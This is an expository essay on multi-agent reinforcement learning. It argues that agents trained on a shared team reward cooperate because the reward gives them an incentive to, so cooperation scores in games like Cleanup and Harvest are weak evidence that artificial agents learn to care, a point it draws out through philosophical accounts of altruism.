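# Shared team reward as a baseline for claims that artificial agents learn to care

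## Rewards, social dilemmas and cooperation scores

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Much of the research is about whether agents cooperate by sharing food, sparing a common resource or doing unrewarded work for the group. Some researchers also hope that such agents can help explain how people come to cooperate and care about one another. A small simulation can show why cooperative behaviour alone is weak evidence of caring.

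Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, modelled an animal experiment in which a capuchin monkey with food can share it with a neighbour behind a mesh. Their simulation has two agents. At each step, the "Possessor" either eats or passes food to the "Partner", which has no food of its own and takes no actions. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and only a meal restores it. Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under several reward schemes. In one, only its own energy counts. In another, they added half of the Partner's need to the Possessor's own, so that feeding a hungry Partner gives the Possessor half as much reward as eating when it is hungry itself. Under that scheme, an observer who sees the Possessor repeatedly pass food, but doesn't see the reward, can't tell whether it cares about the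 Partner or is acting for the reward.

### How a single agent learns

A reinforcement learning agent has a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. After every action, the environment produces a new situation and a number called the reward. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the game. Training programs usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an apple now. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

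Most of the agents in this literature also learn a value estimate, which is a forecast of the return that will follow from a given situation. The training program compares the outcome of an action with this forecast, and makes the action more likely in future if the outcome was better and less likely if it was worse. A situation that gives no immediate reward, such as standing beside a river that somebody has just cleaned, can therefore acquire a high value if rewards tend to follow it. "Value" in this technical sense is a prediction of the agent's own reward, which is different from the way a person values a friend.

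The reward function is the short piece of code that computes the reward, and everything the agent learns depends on it. Byrnes illustrates this in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* with a program that learns a board game from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the two signs would make the same training produce a program that is expert at losing.

### Games with several learners

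When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing, because it includes the other agents and their policies keep changing. The usual formal description is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the agents' joint action changes the state, and a reward function *R*ᵢ for each agent *i*. The relation between these reward functions determines what kind of game it is.

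In a common-payoff game, all agents have the same reward function, *R*₁ = *R*₂ = … = *R*ₙ, so no outcome can be good for one agent and bad for another. Designers often create such a game by giving every agent the same team reward in training, usually the sum or mean of all agents' payoffs. Common-payoff games can still be hard because the agents have to coordinate and the shared reward doesn't show which of them earned it.

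In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly conflict. The best-known cases are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. In one standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −1.

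*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives a more exact definition of a social dilemma for larger groups and longer games. Each agent must get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than a cooperator gets when defectors exploit it. Defection must also bring more reward than cooperation either when few of the others cooperate (which the paper calls fear) or when many do (greed). This definition is slightly broader than the everyday one, since defection needs to bring more reward only in some circumstances. A dilemma is intertemporal if defection is the better choice in the short run and its harm to the group builds up later.

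The same map with the same apples can pose a social dilemma or not, depending on the reward used to train the agents. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) run one learning algorithm on each of the nine social dilemma games in their *SocialJax* suite, under individual rewards and again under a common reward. The agents face a social dilemma only under individual rewards. Readers of a study that used "a social dilemma" therefore still need to check how the agents were rewarded in training.

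### Cleanup and Harvest

Two grid games recur throughout the literature. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) calls them standard benchmarks, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) still uses both. In the versions of Hughes and colleagues, five agents move around a grid, each seeing only its own surroundings, and an agent gets one point for every apple it eats.

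In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while a separate body of water fills with waste. New waste appears with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apple growth slows as the waste builds up and stops at 40 per cent coverage. The episode begins just past this point, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no points and takes time away from eating. As McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) explain in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, the cleaning action reaches only a short distance, so the cleaner has to leave the orchard. An agent earns more by staying among the apples while others clean, but if every agent stays there, no apples grow. Some versions also deduct points for cleaning. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the agents' policies, an agent loses a point each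 time it uses the cleaning beam.

Harvest has no river. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built it as a "commons game" similar to ones that experimenters had used with human players. An apple grows back faster the more uneaten apples there are around it, and a patch that agents have stripped bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. The chance of regrowth per step differs between versions:

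| Apples within radius 2 | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| two | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| three or more | 0.05 | 0.025 |

With the first set of numbers, a square with three apples near it refills after 20 steps on average, and a square with one apple near it after 200, a fifth of a 1,000-step episode. The agent that eats an apple gets the whole point, but the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone. Perolat and colleagues point out that even an agent that understood this dilemma could not change the outcome by holding back alone, since the others would go on eating.

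Cooperation thus means unrewarded work in Cleanup and self-restraint in Harvest. Economists call Cleanup a public goods dilemma and Harvest a commons dilemma. In Hughes and colleagues' versions of both games, agents can also punish one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. The sanction in the original Harvest instead removed the target from play for 25 steps, without directly changing anyone's score.

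In descriptions of these games, words such as "tempt" and "selfish" refer only to payoffs. A selfish agent is one that the designer trained to maximize its own points.

### What the collective return counts

An agent's environment payoff is the points the game gives it, before researchers add any social term. The usual cooperation score is the collective return, the total payoff of all agents over an episode. Some papers, including those by Perolat et al. and Hughes et al., divide this total by the length of the episode. This doesn't affect comparisons within a study, but it makes raw figures harder to compare across studies, which also differ in their rules.

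In Cleanup and Harvest, the score amounts to apples eaten minus fines. One use of the beam removes 51 points from the total, cancelling out 51 apples. A group could manage its orchard well and still score badly because its members punish one another.

The total also does not show how rewards were divided among the agents. The collective return is 500 if five agents have 100 points each, or if one has 500 and the other four have none. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed incentives, and they reported several. One is equality, which they compute from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Equality is 1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Another is sustainability, the average time at which rewards arrive, which drops when agents strip the map early. Guo and colleagues add a measure of behavior for each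 game, such as the number of river tiles cleaned in Cleanup and the number of apples left standing in Harvest.

These extra measures are useful because they describe what the agents did more fully than the collective return alone, but they don't show why the agents did it. The number of cleaned tiles is the same whether the cleaners worked for a team reward, for a bonus attached to cleaning, or because they had somehow come to value the other agents' meals.

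### Added rewards and comparison runs

Agents trained separately on their own environment payoffs often fail to cooperate in these games, which is why researchers change the reward. A prosocial intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds to an agent's environment payoff to make it behave better towards others. In the notation of Mohamed and colleagues an agent then learns from

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ,

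where *r*ᵢ is its own payoff and *F*ᵢ is a social term that depends on how all the agents are doing. The simplest social term adds the other agents' payoffs, each multiplied by an other-regarding weight *w*. At *w* = 0 the agent is selfish, and at *w* = 1 it learns from the sum of everyone's payoffs, which is a team reward. Yoshida and Man set the corresponding weight at 0.5. Hughes and colleagues instead subtract something when an agent earns more than the others, or less. Most of these terms, as Mohamed and colleagues observe, read the other agents' rewards directly, a kind of access that people do not have to one another's experience.

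The word "intrinsic" can mislead here because in psychology it describes a person's motive to do an activity for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is an extra term added to the points from the game, and the designer writes both.

To find out what an added term does, researchers need a baseline, a comparison run that differs in a known way. The selfish baseline trains the same agents only on their own payoffs. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026), two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a gamble that also affects the partner. A "guilt" term penalises the chooser when the gamble leaves the partner with less than the expected amount. Mehta and Shah trained the agents with penalties of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.118, and estimated the last value from people's happiness ratings in a similar task. They kept the other training settings fixed,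 so the run with no penalty is the selfish baseline for the other three.

An ablation reruns an experiment with one component removed to test whether the result depends on it. In a later version of the food-sharing task, the Possessor must infer the Partner's energy from an outward "expression", which it learns to do with a small decoding network. Yoshida and Man reran some conditions without training the decoder. The selfish baseline is also an ablation, since it removes the social term.

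A selfish baseline can show that the added term matters, but a study also needs agents trained on a team reward to show that the term does something a team reward would not. Hughes and colleagues rejected this comparison as "not a relevant baseline" for their research, mainly because maximising joint utility assumes away the emergence of altruism in individuals, which they wanted to study. They also had practical objections, including that a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards. Their main reason justifies not offering team reward as an explanation of altruism, but it does not justify omitting it as a control, since a control is useful precisely when it produces the behaviour without the thing under study.

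### The compact generator hypothesis

These results are of interest beyond engineering because of the compact generator hypothesis, the claim that a few simple innate drives plus learning are enough to produce human-like values. On this view, the genome sets up some fairly crude sources of reward and a powerful learning system, but contains no rule about loyalty or fairness. People learn such values over a lifetime of experience.

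Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot wire a reward in advance to a concept such as "my family", because the concept forms during life, at no predictable place in the brain. Genes can wire a reward to a signal whose location is fixed, such as the input from the eyes when a cute face appears. Commenters objected that evolution had older bodily control systems to build on, which may let genes specify goals more richly than Turner allows. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues instead that values are mainly social constructions held in language and only loosely tied to innate drives. In a discussion of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, one commenter replied that a simple reward function does not make the learned values simple, because much of their content comes from experience.

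Cooperation results can serve as a working model of how innate drives produce social behaviour. A prosocial intrinsic reward takes only a line or two of code, so it can plausibly stand in for an innate drive, and the training run stands in for a lifetime of learning. If agents with this reward start to clean a river without being given a rule about rivers, a small generator seems to have produced much richer social behaviour. Hughes and colleagues do not state the compact generator hypothesis, but their first research aim, to understand which biases in individuals lead human groups to cooperate, is similar in spirit. Yoshida and Man likewise start from a basic biological drive, the regulation of the body's internal state, and look for what has to be added before one agent will feed another. The human case remains unexplained, and Byrnes, who regards innate drives as the brain's reward function,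 treats how they lead to compassion as an open problem.

The analogy supports the hypothesis only if the agents learned a concern that their reward did not already specify. This is value generation, which is more than learning new behaviour. A Possessor whose reward includes half of the Partner's need may well have to learn that passing food meets that need, but the need itself was in its reward before training began.

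## Why agents paid by a team reward cooperate

A short calculation on the prisoner's dilemma shows how much of a partner's payoff an agent's reward must contain before cooperation becomes the better move. Take the payoffs from the previous section, 3 points each for two cooperators, 1 each for two defectors and 5 for a lone defector, but give the lone defector's partner 0 instead of −1. Suppose a designer trains both agents on

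*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *w r*ⱼ,

where *w* is again the weight on the partner's payoff, *r*ⱼ. The agent's reward in each of the four outcomes is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If the partner cooperates, the agent does better by cooperating when 3 + 3*w* > 5, or *w* > 2/3. If the partner defects, the agent does better by cooperating when 5*w* > 1 + *w*, or *w* > 1/4. Each threshold is the number of points the agent gives up by cooperating divided by the number its partner gains. The agent gives up 2 points and the partner gains 3 if the partner cooperates, and the agent gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4 if the partner defects.

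When *w* is below 1/4, defection is dominant, meaning that it is the better move whatever the partner does. Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant. Between the two thresholds, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move, so there are two stable outcomes in which one agent always cooperates and the other always defects. The agents can also both randomise. At *w* = 1/2, for example, neither can improve on cooperating two times in three if the other does the same. An observer of either unequal outcome would probably call the cooperator generous and the defector exploitative, although both agents put the same weight on their partner's payoff.

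Biologists have other names for these altered games. According to *Helping in humans and other animals*, when two animals depend heavily on each other, a game with prisoner's dilemma payoffs can become, in terms of fitness, either a "snowdrift" game, which has the structure of the middle band, or a "prisoner's delight", in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the other animal does.

At *w* = 1 the reward is a team reward. Each agent gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Any switch from defection to cooperation raises both agents' rewards, so the game is no longer a dilemma.

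*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are all zero or negative. Two agents trained on their own payoffs settled on mutual defection, for a joint total of −4 per round. Two agents trained on the average of both payoffs settled on mutual cooperation, for a total of −2. In another run, each agent could choose whether to pool its reward, and pooling took effect only if both agreed. Both agents learned to defect and the total was again −4, so in these runs averaging produced cooperation only when the experimenters imposed it. Cooperation did appear when agents could instead trade half-shares in each other's payoffs over longer episodes, but slowly and after an initial drift towards defection.

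### Weights, shares and reward transfer

Many papers report the share of its reward that an agent keeps, where this account uses a weight. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study a scheme they call reward exchange, in which each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others:

*r*ᵢ′ = *s r*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (sum of the others' payoffs).

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which action is best, so only the ratio between the two coefficients matters. That ratio is *w* = (1 − *s*)/((*n* − 1)*s*), so *s* = 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*w*). With two agents, each agent keeps 60 per cent of its own reward at a weight of 2/3, 80 per cent at a weight of 1/4, and half under a team reward.

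Willis and colleagues look for the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while still doing at least as well by cooperating as by defecting. They call this share the self-interest level of the game. In their own prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is 75 per cent, or *w* = 1/3. This game has no middle band, because cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3. The version in the previous section has no middle band either, since both thresholds fall at 1/2. The band between 1/4 and 2/3 therefore comes from the particular payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

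The share that agents can keep shrinks as the group grows. If a cooperator gives up 1 point and the others divide a gain of 3 between them, the self-interest level is 3/(3 + (*n* − 1)), which is 60 per cent for three agents and 25 per cent for ten. The required weight *w* is nevertheless 1/3 at every group size, so each agent must count every other agent a third as much as itself. Agents in the larger group keep less because there are more others to count.

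Equal sharing can also make players give away more of their reward than cooperation requires. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which the players form a ring and each one's cooperation helps only one neighbour. With ten players, equal sharing would leave each of them 25 per cent of its reward, but each could keep 75 per cent by giving a quarter to the one player whose cooperation it needs. The arrangement that lets players keep the most is the minimal reward transfer matrix, a table of the fraction of its reward each player gives to each of the others. For games with a less regular structure, Willis and colleagues compute this matrix with a linear program, though the computing time roughly triples with each added player.

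The paper presents reward transfer as a contract in which self-interested agents give up part of their future reward because doing so changes how the others will act. It explicitly distinguishes this from altruism. However, apart from a constant factor, exchanging rewards gives an agent the same training signal as adding a weight on other agents' rewards. The same line of code can therefore represent concern for a partner or a profit-sharing agreement, and nothing in the resulting behaviour favours either description.

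### Given and transformed payoffs

Social psychologists have terms for what the weight does. The book chapter *Interdependence theory* traces the theory of that name to John Thibaut and Harold Kelley's work in 1959 and their fuller statement of it in 1978. As *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* explains it, the theory starts from a "given matrix", the payoffs set by a game's rules. Each person transforms these payoffs according to how they want outcomes distributed between themselves and others, then acts on the resulting "effective matrix".

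In the example above, the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the given matrix. Someone who counts the partner's points as fully as his own has an effective matrix of 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one of them cooperates, and 2 for mutual defection, so he cooperates. Someone who mainly wants to finish ahead subtracts the partner's points from his own. He scores 5 for defecting against a cooperator, −5 for cooperating with a defector, and 0 when both make the same choice, so he defects.

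Interdependence theory explains why people often depart from game theory's predictions by proposing that they transform the payoffs they are given, which raises the question of how a person came to transform them that way. In a team-reward experiment, the designer transforms the payoffs before training begins. The agent learns only from the transformed payoffs, called the effective matrix, which contains no dilemma. It cooperates for the same reason that a selfish agent defects, because the move brings more reward. Incentive alignment is enough to explain this, without supposing that the agent cares in the sense of valuing its partner's welfare for its own sake.

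For many larger games the result follows from the definition of a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues require that the group's total payoff rises whenever one agent switches to cooperation, whatever the others are doing. Under a team reward each agent's reward is this total (or a fixed fraction of it), so cooperation must be dominant. Hughes and colleagues use a looser definition, which admits games where the total is highest when somebody defects. Willis and colleagues construct one, called Too Many Cooks in Prison, where three players do best as a group if exactly two cooperate. A team reward removes the conflict of interest here too, but the players still have to settle which of them will defect.

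### Credit assignment and lazy agents

Agents with a team reward have every incentive to cooperate, but they still have to learn by trial and error which actions raise that reward. This is the credit assignment problem, and sharing the reward can make it harder.

A team reward makes it harder for an agent to detect the effect of its own actions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that seven agents harvest apples, and that each one's haul over some period fluctuates independently by about 5 apples. The total then fluctuates by about 13, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows with the square root of their number. If one agent finds a route that brings in 2 more apples, it has to detect that gain against fluctuations of 5 if it is rewarded for its own haul, and of 13 if it is rewarded for the team's. It therefore needs about seven times as much experience to detect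 the gain equally well from the team reward.

When an agent cleans a river, however, the extra apples go mostly to whoever is in the orchard, so a cleaner trained on its own payoff gets hardly any signal that cleaning was useful. A team reward provides that signal, but with a lot of noise. An intermediate weight can be a good compromise. At *w* = 1/2, the background in the example falls from 13 to about 8, which makes improvements in the agent's own harvesting much easier to detect. The signal for apples that others eat is halved, but its ratio to the background falls by only about a sixth.

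In the related lazy agent problem, some agents contribute little and benefit from the work of others. Once one agent has a workable routine, the team keeps earning reward even if a second agent does nothing. If the second agent's early attempts to help get in the way and lower the reward, training makes it less likely to try again. "Lazy" describes only the behaviour. Under a full team reward, an idle agent loses as much from an unpicked apple as every other agent does, so it gains nothing at their expense. An idle agent trained on its own payoff may look the same while profiting from the others' work.

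An agent that appears devoted to others may be working for its share of the reward. Kölle and colleagues trained two agents on a small Cleanup map and divided all rewards equally between them. The agent that started nearer the river became the cleaner, and the other became the harvester. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes recordings of seven-agent groups in the same game. Before training with reward exchange, three players cleaned at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time and ate nothing, but it received part of the reward for every apple the others ate. *Social diversity and social preferences* reports more rigid specialisation in populations whose members all have the same reward mixture. Some agents take on the prosocial work and keep doing it however the group around them changes, which the paper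 regards as a failure to learn a general policy.

### Team reward in nine games

Guo and colleagues measured how these opposing effects balance out by training agents in their SocialJax games at three intermediate weights as well as under individual and common rewards. These are the mean returns:

| Game | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 1 (team reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
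| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

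Team reward beats individual reward in all nine games, as the incentive argument predicts, but the size of the advantage varies widely. In Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away, the return keeps rising as the weight on team reward increases, until agents receive only team reward. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the temptation to free-ride is especially strong there. In Coop Mining, where agents can dig iron alone or gold together, a weight of 0.25 is enough.

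In Clean Up, the return peaks at a weight of 0.5 and is 46 per cent lower under the full team reward. Runs at the peak varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 340, but the gap of 810 is more than twice that. Agents at the peak cleaned about as many river tiles as agents on the full team reward (about 107 against 110) but collected far more apples.

In this game, reducing the weight on other agents' payoffs from 1 to 0.5 nearly doubled the group's score, so a higher score does not show that agents care more about one another. The score under team reward is also not the highest achievable. A new prosocial reward that outperforms team reward in Clean Up may simply be easier to learn from.

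*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level* found a similar pattern with a different procedure. Its agents first learned to play selfishly, in groups that grew from one member to seven, and then continued training while the experimenters gradually increased the amount of reward the agents exchanged. This start was deliberately difficult, because the agents had to abandon habits that had brought them reward. In Commons Harvest, the paper's version of Harvest, the average group total was 295 at a weight of 1/3 and 540 at a weight of 0.4. In Clean Up, the best average came at a weight of 0.5. The experimenters then trained new groups that had not gone through the selfish phase with other agents. These groups also did best at the intermediate weights, where they outperformed groups on a full team reward.

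Both papers suggest that keeping some individual reward eases credit assignment and discourages lazy agents. This explanation fits the curves, but neither paper tested it separately, for instance by giving agents better information about their own contribution while keeping the weight fixed. Learning can go badly wrong even when agents' interests coincide. Once the seven agents in Commons Harvest had what amounted to a team reward, they still collected less in total than a single agent had collected alone, so all seven would have earned more if six of them had stayed out of the way.

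Poor results under individual reward can have a similar cause. In Externality Mushrooms, a game studied in the same paper, some mushrooms reward only the eater and others reward the whole group. Eating a mushroom makes more of its kind grow, so choosing the group's mushrooms is the better policy even for a selfish agent. Selfish agents found this policy when the group grew one member at a time, but when all five started together, they almost exclusively ate the mushrooms that rewarded only themselves. Part of the gain from a team reward in such a game may therefore come from making a profitable policy easier to find, rather than from removing a real conflict of interest.

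### Hidden gifts

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) gives the clearest case of agents failing to cooperate even though they have nothing to gain by defecting. Two agents share a small grid world with two locked doors and one key. An agent gets 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both get another point if both doors are open. The agent that uses the key first must therefore drop it for the other. It loses nothing by doing so, since it no longer needs the key. But each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it and left it there. Malenfant and Richards call this a hidden gift.

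Nine algorithms were trained on the task, including several designed specifically for credit assignment in teams. Each had ten runs of 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel copies of the environment. With all nine, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Some still opened their own doors reliably, but others lost even that skill and dropped the key less often than random agents did.

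Malenfant and Richards then gave the agents more information without changing the rewards. None of the four algorithms they retested improved when each agent was told whether its door was open and whether it held the key. Telling each agent what action it had just taken helped only one, a basic policy-gradient method, and the other three still failed. The policy-gradient agents could now connect a later group reward with having dropped the key, and they opened both doors far more often than random agents, although success varied widely between runs.

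A mathematical analysis suggested a further obstacle, which is that the group reward an agent can expect from dropping the key depends on whether its partner has learned to use it, and the partner's policy keeps changing during training. Correcting for this effect made the successful agents more consistent.

The agents went from hoarding the key to passing it on once they had a record of their own last move. They had no new information about their partner and no new reason to value its success. A study that credits a prosocial reward with a similar change would have to rule out that the reward only helped its agents learn, perhaps because it came sooner or was easier to connect with their own actions.

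### Predators that do better without sharing

In *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022), simulated predators that kept their own rewards coordinated robustly and outperformed predators that shared theirs. Sharing led to free-riding, and its benefits stopped growing at a small group size. It was also not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one predator could do better for itself by changing its behaviour alone.

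Free-riding of this kind is possible only if some penalty falls on the individual. If predators divide the prey but each is penalized for its own effort, a predator can gain by letting the others do the chasing. A strict team reward pools penalties as well as prizes, so one agent can't gain while another loses. When a paper reports a "shared reward", readers therefore need to check whether the agents shared the penalties too or only the prizes.

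Later work on simulated hunting had different results. *What does it take to hunt together?*, eLife's summary of research by Tsutsui and colleagues, says the predators learned to hunt together because of the reward of sharing food and the difficulty of catching prey alone. Some took complementary roles, with one chasing the prey while another ambushed it. But in the published reviews of the study, *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, one reviewer observed that groups of three seemed to get the same results without sharing, and found it hard to see how the word "cooperation" could apply where there was no shared reward.

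The reviewer defines cooperation as including shared reward. Most papers in this literature instead measure what agents do and how much they earn. By those measures, predators can hunt together whether each is after a share of the prey or its own catch. Agents can score highly in either case, and a low score may mean only that they failed to learn what their reward favoured.

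## What caring would add to cooperation

Suppose one agent in Cleanup spends the whole episode cleaning while the others eat. Whether it is altruistic depends on which of at least four meanings of the word we use, and a cooperation score does not distinguish between them.

In the broadest sense, which some primatologists and psychologists use, altruism is any behaviour that benefits another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*). A stricter sense, found in the social sciences, adds that the actor must bear a cost and have no foreseeable way of recovering it. Biologists count costs and benefits in offspring, so an organism is altruistic if its behaviour lowers its own reproductive fitness and raises another's. *The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz 2018) explains that natural selection can still favour such behaviour if it helps relatives enough to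 outweigh the helper's own loss. Most philosophers instead define altruism by its motive, and require the actor to want the other's welfare for its own sake, which is what caring means.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that altruism in the biological sense can occur without altruism in the philosophical sense, and vice versa. An organism with no mind can be a biological altruist. The cells of a body, for instance, often benefit other cells to their own detriment. A mother who wants her child to thrive for the child's sake has altruistic motives, even though caring for the child usually increases her own reproductive success. Sober and Wilson also argued that evolution makes altruistic motives likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* lists a critique of that argument and a reply, but the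 distinction between the two senses does not depend on the argument.

A cleaner trained on a team reward fits the four senses to different degrees:

| Sense of altruism | Does the cleaner qualify? |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour benefits another | Yes, because the others' apples grow |
| Its behaviour is costly to itself | Yes in environment payoff, no in the reward it learns from |
| Its behaviour persists because it helped | Yes, by analogy: training reinforced cleaning because the others' apples raised the reward |
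| It acts for the others' welfare | The behaviour does not show this |

### Concern for another and relief for oneself

*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defines altruism as a motivational state with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare. A person pursues an ultimate goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. The difference shows when the person finds an easier way to get that other thing. In the paper's example, Suzie is unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds two concert tickets in her mail, walks past Frank and invites John, which suggests that her attention to Frank was a means of getting to the concert.

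Under this definition, caring doesn't require sacrifice. Someone can hug a friend for the friend's sake without giving anything up, and a hero who faces more danger may also receive greater rewards. It also doesn't matter whether helping is pleasant, because people are usually pleased to get what they wanted, even when they wanted something other than the pleasure.

The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing whether people ever have such a goal. He separates empathic concern, a warm, compassionate feeling for someone in need, from personal distress, which is feeling anxious or upset oneself. Personal distress gives people a selfish reason to help, since it may stop when the other's suffering does. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he also distinguishes feeling *for* someone from feeling *as* they feel. For example, one can feel concern for an unconscious accident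 victim, who feels nothing. The primatologist Frans de Waal replied that empathy is almost always directed at both self and other, because the other's situation becomes partly one's own. Yoshida and Man's reward, which adds the Partner's need to the Possessor's, is closer to de Waal's account than to Batson's.

In one of Batson's experiments, students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks that she found very unpleasant. They could offer to take her place. Some would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, and others were free to leave. The experimenters also varied empathy by making Elaine's values look similar to the student's own or very different. If empathy leads people to help only because feeling it is unpleasant, students with high empathy should help less when they can easily leave. But an easy exit reduced helping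 only among students with low empathy.

Critics objected that leaving might not bring relief, because students who felt strongly for Elaine might expect to keep thinking about her. Stocks and colleagues (2009) therefore varied how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the victim, and empathy was still associated with helping when they thought it would be easy. But when Batson's team described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even highly empathic students tended to leave if they could.

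Weighting a partner's payoff in an agent's reward resembles a different selfish motive, helping in order to share the other person's joy. Batson and Shaw acknowledge that their experiments on rewards for being the helper do not test this explanation, because someone who wants to share the joy doesn't mind who provides the help. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes a test that varied whether potential helpers would hear about the improvement of a woman in need. People who help only to share the joy have little reason to help if they will never hear the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the evidence appears to challenge each selfish explanation Batson's group tested, although some researchers remain unconvinced. It is harder to withhold this information from a learning agent, because the partner's payoff normally still enters the agent's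 reward even if a designer hides the partner from view.

### Reward and learned value

A trained agent may be pursuing neither its partner's welfare nor its own reward. Reward is a training signal. In a typical system, the policy receives observations and produces actions, and the reward is not among its inputs, so the designer can delete the reward function once training stops and the agent will play exactly as before.

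Several mechanisms inside an agent could therefore produce the same helpful behaviour. A Possessor might follow a fixed routine triggered by a certain pattern on the screen. It might plan ahead to maximise total points, or it might represent the Partner's hunger and choose actions that relieve it. If these mechanisms lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, so which one the agent learns depends on the network, the learning algorithm and the range of situations it meets.

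Piccinini and Schulz count an internal state as a desire if it represents which goals to pursue and moves the organism towards them, whether or not the organism can reason about that state. Reflexes don't qualify, so a cow does not act altruistically when her milk-ejection reflex provides us with milk. By this standard, a policy that has only learned a fixed response to an image has no desire to help, even if the response is useful.

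Piccinini and Schulz also argue that learning from reward can produce an ultimate desire for another's good. If a group rewards its members for wanting to help, a member may come to want this for the sake of helping, and no longer calculate its own benefit. They call this "nonclassical" altruism, because a self-serving process produced a desire for another's good. If they are right, an agent shaped by reward may still care. But in their account reward strengthens a desire that must first have arisen in some other way, whereas trial-and-error training can start from random actions and requires no desire. Their argument therefore doesn't show that training on a team reward will produce caring.

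Because a team reward counts all points equally, the agent may never need to learn whose points are whose. Batson holds that altruism and egoism both require a person to see self and other as distinct individuals. An agent that pursued only the team's total would have a goal that includes its partner's payoff, but it might have no concept of the partner as someone who could fare well or badly.

Calling part of the reward "intrinsic" does not establish what the agent values either. A bonus of 0.5 whenever the partner eats has the same effect on training if the designer makes it part of the game's rules and calls it "extrinsic", because the learner usually receives only the sum. Papers also use the labels differently. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use "intrinsic reward" for an agent's private payoff before any concern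 for others is added, whereas a prosocial intrinsic reward is the term that represents that concern.

### Hard cases

A nurse who works only for pay relieves pain, notices who needs help most and puts up with night shifts. She does not care about her patients in the sense defined above, because their recovery matters to her only as a condition of her salary. But Batson and Shaw point out that a person can have several ultimate goals at once, so a colleague on the same pay may also want the patients to recover for their own sake. The two nurses may be indistinguishable on an ordinary shift.

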